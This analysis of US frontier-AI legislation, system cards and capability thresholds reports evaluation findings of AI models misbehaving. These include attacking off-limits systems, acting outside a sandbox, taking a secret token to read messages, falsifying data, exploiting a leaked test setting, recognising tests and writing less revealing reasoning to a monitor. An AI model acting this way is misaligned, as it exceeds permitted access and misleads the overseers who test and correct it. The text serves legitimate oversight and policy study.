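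The part on frontier models would turn several company practices into federal duties. Large developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework with risk thresholds, protection for model weights, and rules for release and internal use. Developers would also have to publish a report, much like a system card, with each new model. Whistleblowers, including contractors, would be protected and could claim twice their lost pay if a company punished them, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*.

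In exchange, the draft would have preempted for three years every state or local law that specifically targets the development of AI models. States could still have regulated how people use AI. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the clause could displace the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Fiefia was among 203 state lawmakers from 42 states who signed a letter against it, fearing that technology companies would use the clause in court to strike down other state measures. Industry, civil society and labour groups also opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

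On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a new version of the frontier part as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). They narrowed the preemption clause by subject but removed its time limit:

| | California's SB 53 | June draft | FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of the framework | Up to the company, on ten topics | Company's framework, which a licensed verifier must find adequate | Must meet minimum requirements set by a federal official |
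| Large developer | More than $500 million in annual revenue | More than $500 million in revenue | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, over 36 months |
| Outside checks | Optional | Licensed verifier for large developers | Annual compliance audit for large developers, plus a licensed verifier for very large ones |
| Power to halt a model | None | Court injunctions for violations | Emergency orders |
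| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million per day | $10 million per violation per day for breaking an emergency order, $1 million for breaking the transparency or verification rules |
| State laws | – | No laws aimed at AI development, for three years | No new duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reporting, with no end date |

The federal bill's definition of a large developer would cover well-funded companies that have little revenue. Suppose B trains its model further, to 1.1×10^26 FLOP, and has spent $1.2 billion on AI development in three years. Its $200 million in annual revenue would keep it out of California's top category, but under the federal bill it would be a large developer and would need a framework and a yearly audit. A developer is "very large" if it has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development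 in the past 36 months.

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after finding that the danger still existed. Anyone who deliberately broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), no other federal power could be used to restrict a frontier model on these grounds. This would limit a president's ability to improvise such restrictions using other powers.

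### Would preemption freeze a weak standard?

Opponents of preemption fear that Congress would adopt a weak rule, forbid the states to improve on it and then leave it unchanged for years. The fear of a weak rule does not fit the July bill very well, because the bill's audits, minimum requirements, daily fines and emergency orders all go beyond SB 53. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the minimum requirements for frameworks every year, so they could become stricter without a new statute.

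Other parts of the bill could become outdated. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but not lower them. If better algorithms made models trained with 5×10^25 FLOP dangerous, only Congress could bring them within the Act. States could not fill every gap, because the clause on incident reporting covers incidents with any "AI model", not only frontier models. Read literally, it would stop California from using an AI-specific law to make a developer report a theft of its model weights, even if the model was too small for the federal duty to apply.

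Much would also depend on who wrote the minimum requirements. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary, and an administration that considers Utah's disclosure bill unfixable might require very little. California could now respond with a stricter law, but the July bill would prevent it from doing so.

The licensed verifiers would have to judge whether a very large developer's safeguards ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is. This standard could be lenient. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected loss is $1 billion, so the model could pass if its expected benefits were $2 billion, although few people would call a 1% chance of such a disaster safe. The standard would also be hard to apply, because nobody can yet estimate the probability of such a disaster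 with much confidence.

The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far, wants state laws to remain in force until their federal replacements are ready, according to Capitol Releases. Under the July text, large developers would have a year after enactment to publish a federal framework, but the clause preempting state laws has no such delay. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, states could lose the power to enforce their framework rules that day, and a large developer might have no enforceable framework until 1 March 2028.

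The clause might not void the existing laws. It forbids states to "adopt or enforce" any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers. Trahan's office wrote that the clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. But California could argue that duties in force since January 2026 are not new, and the courts would have to decide.

At the December debate, Fiefia criticised a three-year freeze, saying "three years is a lifetime in AI". The June draft included that time limit. His objection is stronger against the July bill, whose preemption clause would last until Congress repealed it.

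### After the November elections

Neither proposal has become law. The Great American AI Act remained a discussion draft. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by early September. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress begins in January 2027 must start again.

The elections in November 2026 changed the bill's direction. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trahan has been rewriting the bill and may proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. On 19 November she published a summary of a version with "floor preemption", in which federal law sets a minimum and more protective state laws remain in force. This version would also expand incident reporting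 and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. By the end of November she had not released the full text.

A federal floor would remove most of the danger that Congress freezes a weak standard, but also most of what industry hopes to gain, because companies would still have to follow every stricter state rule. Courts would also need a way to decide which law is stricter. New York has a dedicated regulator but no special whistleblower protection, while California has whistleblower protection but no dedicated regulator, so a judge could not easily say which law is stricter overall. Comparing the laws provision by provision would be more workable, but it would preserve more of the patchwork of state rules.

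Trump could veto a bill that preserved stricter state laws. If every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override the veto. To become law, a bill would therefore probably need to preempt more state law than Trahan's latest version does.

Other proposals range from technical testing to outright bans, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026):

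- **Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act:** Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced this bill in September. It would ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal safety agency exists.
- **Human Control Over AI Act:** Representative Ro Khanna plans to prohibit models that can improve themselves until federal safeguards are in place.
- **AI Kill Switch Act:** Representative Ted Lieu wants covered companies to be able to shut down their systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents.
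- **SAFE AI Act:** Senator Mark Warner has proposed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology lead a process to test and verify models.
- **AI Agent Accountability Act and CLAIM Act:** Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy sponsor the first and Trahan the second. Both would let people sue over hacking by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own.

Lieu's plan would revive the shutdown duty that California's legislature abandoned after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Scott Wiener, who wrote that bill and SB 53, has also won a seat in the House. He now wants federal law to include safety standards that independent bodies verify, with fines for companies that violate them.

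## System cards as reports to a regulator

California and the European Union already require companies to report on each new frontier model, and the FRONTIER Act would add a federal requirement. Companies were publishing system cards before any of these laws existed, but they write them for the public. A regulator deciding whether to intervene may need different information, so requiring every company to publish a system card may not be enough.

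### What a system card contains

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a good test case because Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI published the card on 3 September 2026, the day it announced Astra's release. The card opens with a seven-point summary, which OpenAI also published separately as a *Safety overview* (2026).

The rest is far longer and covers much more than catastrophic risk. OpenAI reports how well Astra answers medical questions, how often it gets facts wrong and how it treats users under 18. It also reports whether users can get the model to bypass its safeguards, whether the model stays within limits on what it may do, and how well it performs in biology, hacking and AI research.

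Some of the most useful results come from outside testers, but OpenAI also ran its own tests. In one, it gave its models very hard hacking exercises and planted decoys, which were nearby systems that held the answer but that the models had no permission to attack. Astra never mounted a substantial attack on the decoys, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 55.4% of cases at its highest reasoning setting.

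The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, built a different simulation. The model again faces a hard hacking exercise, but earlier attempts have failed and someone seems to have left the internet connection on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, such as offering harmful code to simulated open-source projects. It did so in 2 of 500 runs when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. OpenAI's test alone would have made Astra look more reliable than it was.

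Companies decide most of what goes in a system card, so cards vary. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi called OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" after reading two of Anthropic's. Anthropic's cards also differ from one another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 relies partly on a comparison with an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had judged to pose very low alignment risk (the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions). A reader needs the earlier card to check that judgement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two versions of one model with different safeguards, so the reader must track which results apply to which version.

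### The three documents compared

| | Astra system card | Transparency report under SB 53 | Model Report under the EU's Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main reader | The public | The public | The AI Office |
| When it is due | OpenAI chose the day of release | Before or at the release of a new or substantially modified model | By the day the model goes on the EU market, or up to 15 business days later under certain conditions |
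| Required content | Up to OpenAI, apart from what the law requires | The model's intended uses, restrictions, and types of input and output; large developers add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators | The model's versions and intended behaviour, risk estimates, test methods and results, sample outputs, safeguards and their limitations, and plans for the next six months |
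| What the company may withhold | Anything the law does not require | Material that would reveal trade secrets or endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, with an explanation | Only what national security law requires it to withhold |
| Reasons for the release | Some, by choice | Not required | A detailed justification, the conditions under which it would no longer hold, and an account of how the company made the decision |

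The first two columns can describe the same document, since California accepts a system card that contains the required information. The Astra card contains much more than this. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that SB 53, unlike SB 1047, does not require companies to disclose details of their testing.

The last row shows the largest difference. OpenAI describes the card's section on safeguards as a public summary of an internal Safeguards Report. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group used the full report to make its recommendation, and the company's leadership then decided the safeguards were sufficient. SB 53 doesn't require OpenAI to publish that report or explain what evidence would have changed the decision.

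Under the Code, a company must explain to the AI Office why it considers the risks acceptable and how large a safety margin it has allowed. It must also describe foreseeable conditions that would undermine this reasoning. For a model like Astra, one such condition might be users finding a reliable way around the safeguards against hacking. If that happened, the AI Office could hold the company to its earlier reasoning, and the company would have to update the report.

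### One claim, traced to its source

In the card's summary, OpenAI states that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks. OpenAI ran the whole test itself:

1. It collected 54,218 tasks that its employees had earlier given to Codex, its coding agent. It kept each conversation up to the last step and had both models write that step afresh.
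2. A language model simulated the responses of the software tools, and could run code in a reconstructed copy of the employee's workspace.
3. OpenAI's automated monitor rated each result from 0 to 4. Level 3 means that a reasonable user would probably not expect the behaviour and would strongly object to it, as when a model deletes stored data without asking.
4. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 and Sol received 73. Neither received any at level 4.

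A reader can check that the rates are 0.063% and 0.135%, a reduction of 53%, and whether the difference might be due to chance. If both models were equally prone to serious misbehaviour, the 107 flags would split about evenly, and Astra would get 53 or 54, give or take about five. Astra got 34, which falls short of the expected number by almost four times that margin, so chance is an unlikely explanation if the flags are largely independent of one another.

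It is much harder to check whether the monitor flagged the right cases. OpenAI describes four of the cases the monitor flagged for Astra. In one, an employee asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and the model took a secret access token from a running service and used it to read workplace messages. The monitor seems to have been right to flag these four cases, but they don't show how many serious cases it missed.

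OpenAI writes that it identified misbehaviour by judging the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. But in the same summary, it reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. Some of the fall in flags could therefore come from less revealing reasoning rather than better behaviour. This probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since Astra also did better in tests that looked at its actions, but a reader cannot tell how much it explains.

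The result also applies to a narrower setting than the summary suggests. OpenAI cautions in the body of the card that the simulation is more useful for judging risk inside the company than for measuring safety in public use. Astra also received more flags than Sol for one kind of behaviour, searching for passwords and other credentials.

### What the AI Office could demand

OpenAI has signed the Code, so for a covered model on the EU market it must send the AI Office more than a system card. According to Samwald and colleagues, a Model Report must explain how the company ran and scored each relevant test, and include at least five random samples of the inputs and outputs.

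Five random samples would be almost useless for checking this claim, because with 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks, the chance of including even one is about 0.3%. The AI Office would have to read about 1,600 samples on average to find one. Two other provisions therefore matter more. A company must include any record of a model's actions that materially informs the understanding of a systemic risk, which arguably covers many of the 34 cases. And if the AI Office asks for more random samples, the company must supply a sufficiently large number. Officials could then rate a few thousand results themselves and see how often they disagreed with the monitor.

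Samples can also reveal faults in a test that an outsider could not find from the scores alone. In one biology test, OpenAI asked models to identify which of five designed proteins would bind to a target, without telling them that exactly one would. When staff analysed the transcripts, they found that some development versions of the model had inferred this from a setting in the test software whose name contained "single_true". OpenAI disclosed the flaw and is retiring the test.

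The Code also requires a company either to describe the access and resources it gave outside testers or to arrange for the testers to tell the AI Office directly. The company must include any available reports by these testers, as far as confidentiality agreements allow, and let the testers control the publication of their findings. SB 53 requires large developers to summarise how far outside evaluators were involved, but does not require them to publish the evaluators' reports.

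### When a model recognises a test

According to the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), tests may understate a model's dangers if the model recognises that it is being tested, and models now recognise this more often.

According to the Astra card, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases in the Codex simulation, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had shown such awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so awareness expressed in the models' reasoning does not explain the improvement. The models may also have recognised tests without writing it down.

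Apollo Research, which looks for deception and sabotage in AI models, had three days to test Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Across Apollo's tests, Astra showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. Astra's figure rose to 50.6% at its highest setting. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing time, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

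This problem affects both public and confidential reports, since the AI Office learns little from even an unredacted account of a test if the model recognized that it was being tested. The Code requires companies to reassess the model after release. Samwald and colleagues give several examples of reasons to update a Model Report, including serious incidents and developments that materially undermine the validity of earlier tests. Evidence from real use can then correct conclusions drawn from the tests, but only after the public has access to the model.

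### Late, missing and changing reports

When system cards are voluntary, a company can release a model without one, as xAI did with Grok 4. OpenAI, by contrast, promised before Astra's release to share details of its tests in the card at launch, and did so. Since January 2026, a large frontier developer in California has risked a penalty of up to $1 million if it releases a new frontier model without the required report.

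Europe allows more time for a longer document. If a developer puts a model on the EU market on 1 March 2027 and the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the full Model Report can arrive as late as 22 March. Meanwhile, the developer must send an interim report with its reasons for going ahead and any major changes in the risks that AI poses. The AI Office would have the developer's argument at once but might wait three weeks for most of the evidence, while people were already using the model.

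Cards also change after publication. On 9 September, OpenAI added a warning that finding no failures in its alignment tests did not establish that Astra was reliable in other settings. On 22 September, it corrected Astra's scores for medical questions because it had set up the original tests wrongly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 has a similar change log. Some entries are trivial, such as a corrected test score, but an edit of 10 February narrowed a commitment about "all future models" above a certain capability to "all future frontier models", to match what Anthropic had originally promised.

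OpenAI added another appendix on 29 September for "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. This kind of product might not require a new or updated report under either law. SB 53 requires a new report for a new or substantially modified model, so a new product built on an unchanged model may not need one. Under the Code, a company may have to update its Model Report when it builds a model into other systems in a materially different way. It must also update the report at least every six months if the model is among its most capable on the market, with a few exceptions, such as when the model has not changed.

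### Models in use before release

A company's own staff may use a model long before the public can. The Astra card describes how OpenAI encrypted saved copies of the model and monitored all work in which the model used tools. The monitoring system could alert staff, who could stop the work. Astra also had to pass alignment tests before OpenAI's staff could use it widely as a coding agent. OpenAI published this description on the day of release, so outsiders could not use it to judge the risk while the model was still internal.

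A Model Report has much the same limitation, because a company has to submit one only when it puts a model on the market. The report must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. It must also outline how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months and how more advanced models may differ. A company that updates its report on time therefore gives the AI Office some warning of what it will build next.

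California's rules may produce more information about models that a company never releases, because large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of internal risk even for those models. But the Act does not require them to submit the test results behind the summaries.

### How much companies disclose

The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which the California expert report cited, found large gaps in what developers disclosed about risks and safeguards. Another assessment, which CSET cited in July 2025, found that fewer than half of the companies it reviewed reported substantive tests for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale risks, such as help with biological or cyber terrorism. CSET wrote that even those tests seemed to lack validity.

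Both findings show what companies disclosed before either SB 53 or the EU's duties applied. They are a good argument for requiring some kind of report, but they are less helpful for choosing between SB 53 and the Code, because a company could publish every item on California's list and still rely on a poor test.

### Public or confidential?

The argument for publication is that a company behaves better when outsiders can read its evidence, and many people do read system cards closely. After studying the card for Claude Opus 4.6, thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with Anthropic's decision to release the model but thought the company's process was "breaking down" and might not reach the right answer for Opus 5. A good supervisor would give the same kind of warning, and this one cost the state nothing, but Anthropic had no obligation to act on it.

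Publication also does not necessarily lead a company to hide bad news. OpenAI included UK AISI's finding that Astra attacked targets outside its task, and one of the seven points in OpenAI's summary is that Astra has become harder to monitor. But five of the other six points describe improvements or new protections, as one might expect in a document that customers also read. Outsiders cannot tell which unfavourable results, if any, a company has left out.

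A confidential report can contain information that would be dangerous to publish. OpenAI withheld the names of products in which Astra had found unknown security flaws, because the makers might not have fixed the flaws yet. It also shared its detailed scenarios for biological attacks only with selected outsiders. A regulator may need such details to judge whether the safeguards are adequate. Under the AI Act, the AI Office must treat what companies send it as confidential, so companies have one less reason to withhold information.

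The drawback of secrecy is that the public cannot see whether a Model Report is candid, or whether the AI Office has read it carefully and asked for more. CSET's complaint about the Code's limited transparency therefore also applies to oversight of the regulator. If the AI Office accepted a weak justification for releasing a model, outside experts might never have the chance to object.

OpenAI could safely publish much of what a reader would need to check the Codex claim, including the monitor's error rate, its instructions for rating severity and a larger set of examples with private data removed. The case for secrecy is strong for unpatched security flaws and biological details, but weak for ordinary test methods.

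A law could require both kinds of report without much duplication. Samwald and colleagues allow a company to submit its Model Report through a public link, so the company could publish most of the report as a system card and send the sensitive parts separately. California would need only a small change, because large developers already have to keep the unredacted text of their public documents for five years. The legislature could require them to send that text to the Office of Emergency Services, which already receives their confidential summaries of internal risk.

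## Capability levels as legal thresholds

California and the European Union use measures of size to decide which developers have duties, but largely let each developer decide how dangerous its model is. A legislature could instead write a capability level into the statute. For example, every developer whose model could help a novice make a pathogen would need the same safeguards. This would work only if a level meant the same thing at every company and someone could tell when a model had reached it.

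### The scales now in use

OpenAI sets two capability levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas. High covers abilities that significantly increase existing dangers, and Critical covers abilities that could create a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. In AI research, a model reaches High when its effect, compared with 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches Critical when it fully automates the research, for instance by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024 and keeping up that pace for several months.

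Anthropic began with numbered safety levels, each with its own list of safeguards, but now uses those numbers only for the protections it already has in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, has four thresholds:

- **Known weapons (CB-1):** the model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them.
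- **Novel weapons (CB-2):** the model can stand in for the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon of this kind.
- **Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings:** people rely heavily on the model, and it has enough access, autonomy and stealth that it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.
- **Automated research:** the model can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress accelerates dramatically because of automation.

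For each threshold, Anthropic sets out what it plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do. It does not promise to meet the industry-wide recommendations alone.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is built around critical capability levels. Its 2024 definition of these levels covered any model able to play a part in a severe harm, which is closer to OpenAI's High level than to its Critical level. Google DeepMind (2025) later sharpened the definitions to single out the threats that need the most rigorous treatment. In an update to the same post, it added "tracked capability levels" in some areas from 17 April 2026. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the change, the company begins a proportionate assessment at a tracked level, when a risk is significant but still below a critical level.

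### Do similar labels describe the same ability?

In biology, the lower levels at OpenAI and Anthropic are close, while the upper ones differ more than their names suggest:

| | Who gets the help | What they could do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | Make or obtain, and deploy, a weapon that could do catastrophic damage | No date given |
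| OpenAI Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model runs the equipment itself | Develop a highly dangerous new threat, or produce a new or regulated one without human intervention | No date given |
| Anthropic CB-2 | A team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Design and deploy a new weapon whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19 | The best AI models of 2023 |

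A model that teaches a novice to make a known toxin but cannot help with spreading it might reach OpenAI's High threshold without reaching Anthropic's CB-1, which includes deployment of the weapon. At the upper levels, a model that operated an automated laboratory and produced a known, regulated pathogen on its own would reach OpenAI's Critical threshold but not Anthropic's CB-2, because the weapon would not be new.

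The consequences of reaching a capability level also differ. OpenAI promises to halt development at its Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. At CB-2, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use and to advise policymakers on how to detect and respond to the most worrying threats.

There is less to compare in cybersecurity because Anthropic's policy has no threshold for it, although the company restricted the release of Mythos because of the model's hacking abilities. Anthropic says that the policy covers only its highest priorities and that it deals with legal requirements in separate documents. OpenAI's High level covers models that automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or that automate the discovery and use of exploitable flaws. Its Critical level covers models that can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems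 and write working attacks on them without human intervention, or that can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal.

If a law required each company to act on the capability levels in its main safety policy, OpenAI would have a duty to act on its models' hacking capabilities, but Anthropic would not.

### Compute as a trigger

SB 53 and the AI Act rely mainly on training compute to determine which models they cover. Neither SB 53 nor the EU's Code ties a particular safeguard to a named capability.

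Compute has practical advantages besides being known early. Two engineers with the same records should calculate nearly the same figure, and that figure doesn't depend on how hard anyone tried to make the model do something dangerous.

Training compute is a poor measure of danger because a developer can make a model more capable after training by giving it better tools or more computing power for each task. Samwald and colleagues therefore want risk assessments to consider both. OpenAI applies its Preparedness Framework to any model it plans to release at the frontier, rather than relying on legal compute thresholds. It also applies the framework to a minor update or a "distilled" model (a smaller one trained on the output of a larger one) if the model's abilities rise unexpectedly and significantly.

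Suppose tests show that developer B's model can guide a novice through making a known pathogen, while developer A's model, trained with 7.5 times as much compute, is of little use in biology. A would have every duty in SB 53, but the Act would not apply to B, because B used too little compute. A capability threshold for biology would correctly cover B's model and exclude A's.

Capability would nonetheless be an awkward way to decide which companies a law covers. Nobody knows what a model can do until someone has tested it, so the legislature would have to make every developer test its models first, including small developers far behind the frontier. It makes more sense to use compute to decide which developers must test, and then base the required safeguards on the capabilities the tests find. The AI Act comes closest to this, since the Commission can also designate capable models below the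 compute threshold.

### What the Code requires of a risk tier

For each systemic risk, a signatory must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do. It may add other measures, such as how the model tends to behave. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. If tiers do not suit a risk, the signatory may use other criteria, but Samwald and colleagues do not allow this for the four risks that every signatory must consider.

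The company must then justify why its tiers ensure that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. Its safety margin has to allow for flawed tests, flawed safeguards and improvements in the model after the assessment. Another consideration is the accuracy of similar past assessments, so a company that had twice underestimated its models' hacking skills would have a reason to leave a wider margin.

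If a risk is unacceptable, or will foreseeably become so soon, the company must add safeguards and repeat the whole assessment before going ahead. Reaching a high tier does not by itself stop a release, because the company may go ahead if it judges that its safeguards have reduced the remaining risk enough. The legal effect of a tier in the Code therefore depends on the company's own judgement, unlike that of a speed limit.

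### OpenAI's tiers for regulators

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 serves as its published framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the framework it needs under the Code. It has three tiers for each of three risks:

| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Offers no more than public sources do, or gives material help with known methods of attack | Gives small organisations a substantial boost by automating attacks or the discovery and use of flaws | Almost the same text as Critical |
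| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Adds little to a search engine, or gives minor help to experts | Almost the same text as High | Almost the same text as Critical |
| Loss of control | Completes complex tasks below expert standard, and deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted tests | Roughly matches an expert on long tasks, and can reliably evade detection by several methods | Surpasses top experts and works alone for long periods, while monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion |

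Tier 1 has no counterpart in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI removed the "low" and "medium" levels from that document in 2025 because they did not affect its decisions. Tier 1 is unlikely to affect decisions much either, because it includes models little better than a search engine.

Tier 2 for cyber offence resembles High but is slightly narrower. A model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks that stop attackers from expanding their operations, whoever the attackers are. Tier 2 also requires the model to give a substantial boost to small organisations. If a model mainly helped large criminal groups, a lawyer could argue that it reached High but not Tier 2.

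The tiers for loss of control have no close equivalent in the Preparedness Framework, where the nearest levels measure how much a model speeds up AI research. The new tiers measure a model's skill, autonomy and ability to deceive. A model could automate a great deal of research without hiding anything from its developer, and would then not fit cleanly into Tier 2 or Tier 3. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern AI that improves itself.

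The nuclear and radiological parts contain little detail. The second and third tiers describe only biological and chemical threats, and OpenAI explains that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

OpenAI has published no tiers for harmful manipulation. It left persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework because the risk did not meet its criteria for severe harm, and it still thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. This view has some merit, because the success of an influence campaign depends on how many accounts someone runs as well as on how persuasive each message is. But the Code requires measurable tiers for four risks, including manipulation. The full framework that OpenAI sends to the AI Office may contain tiers that the public summary omits. If it doesn't, OpenAI has not yet met this requirement.

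OpenAI's governance framework also uses California's threshold for harm, which is much lower than the one in the older document. Yet its upper tiers for weapons and hacking repeat, nearly word for word, the older levels designed for enormous disasters. A model might help someone cause the $1 billion in damage that counts as a catastrophe in California well before it reached Tier 3, and possibly before Tier 2.

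In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to halt development at the Critical level. The governance framework contains no such promise and attaches no fixed consequence to any tier. Instead, OpenAI assesses the risk that remains after safeguards and does not release the model if that risk is too high.

### From a test result to a tier

OpenAI sets in advance the scores on automated tests that may indicate a new tier. After running these tests, it considers other evidence, such as attempts by human experts to misuse the model or studies by outside evaluators. The final decision, in OpenAI's words, is "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

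One result from the Astra system card shows how much this judgement has to settle. Astra found previously unknown security flaws in other companies' products. To decide whether that puts the model in Tier 3, OpenAI would need to answer several questions:

- **Were the products critical and well defended?** An operating system that hospitals use might count, but a little-known photo app would not.
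- **How many products are "many"?** The tier gives no number.
- **Did Astra write working attacks?** Finding a flaw is only part of what the tier describes.
- **Did it exploit flaws of every severity?** Twenty minor ones would not be enough.
- **How much did people help?** Someone who chose the target and restarted the model after each failure has arguably intervened.

Two careful experts could disagree on any of these. The Code requires tiers to be measurable, but a tier defined using the word "many" can't be measured until someone picks a number. METR's sample tier depends on how many predefined hacking challenges a model solves, which makes it much easier to check but also easier to get wrong, because success on those challenges may not predict success against a real company.

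In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI concluded from its tests and from expert assessments that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold. OpenAI later rated the model Critical. If a statute had imposed duties from the day a model "reached" the level, OpenAI and the state could have argued over which of these dates counted.

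Astra also exposes a gap at the top of the scale. A model that is Critical in cybersecurity presumably belongs in Tier 3, since the two descriptions are almost identical. But the Code requires at least one tier that the model has not reached, and OpenAI's framework of May 2026 stops at Tier 3. OpenAI would therefore need to define a fourth tier for cybersecurity.

The tiers also have gaps between them. In Apollo Research's tests, Astra often showed awareness of being tested. That seems to exceed the "basic situational awareness" of Tier 1 for loss of control, but it does not show that Astra can reliably evade detection, which Tier 2 requires.

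A court could fairly easily establish whether OpenAI had run the tests it promised, but it would struggle to find that OpenAI had put a model in the wrong tier, because the framework lets the company weigh the evidence as it sees fit.

### When a company cannot rule a level out

Companies have responded to this uncertainty by treating a level as reached when they cannot show otherwise. OpenAI writes that it has done so "out of an abundance of caution", even without direct evidence that a model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic has also applied stricter safeguards as a precaution. In February 2026 it described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results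 were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

Suppose there are 200 models, and 20 of them could help a novice build a weapon. A quick test flags 19 of those 20, but it also flags 108 of the 180 that could not. Only one of the 73 models it clears is dangerous, so the test is good at ruling out a capability level. But only 19 of the 127 models it flags, or about 15%, are dangerous, so it is bad at confirming that a model has reached that level.

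A law that treated every flagged model as dangerous would catch 19 of the 20 dangerous models, but it would also burden 108 that are not dangerous. That may be justified where a single failure could kill thousands of people. It would also hinder legitimate users, though, and Samwald and colleagues warn against reducing a model's value for biomedical research more than necessary.

The rule solves a legal problem by placing the burden of proof on the developer, who has the model and the test results. The state would only have to show that the developer's evidence failed to rule out the capability level. The developer would also have more reason to invest in better tests, since they might show that some restrictions on its model are unnecessary.

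The rule becomes less useful as models improve. Once every leading model passes the quick tests, the level no longer distinguishes between them, and in practice everyone must meet the stricter standard. Anthropic also noticed that its own uncertainty made it harder to persuade governments and other companies that they needed to act.

### Who can move the threshold?

Companies can change their capability levels, as Anthropic did in February 2026. On 10 February, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, its threshold for automating entry-level AI research. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it replaced the policy. The new thresholds omit entry-level research and instead require that a model be able to replace the entire research staff or dramatically accelerate progress.

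Anthropic still takes the underlying concern into account. It had already promised to publish reports on the risk of sabotage by its more capable models, and it now has a separate threshold for misaligned systems. But it replaced a threshold with a higher one while its model was close to the original. A regulator who relied on the company's own levels would have had to accept the change.

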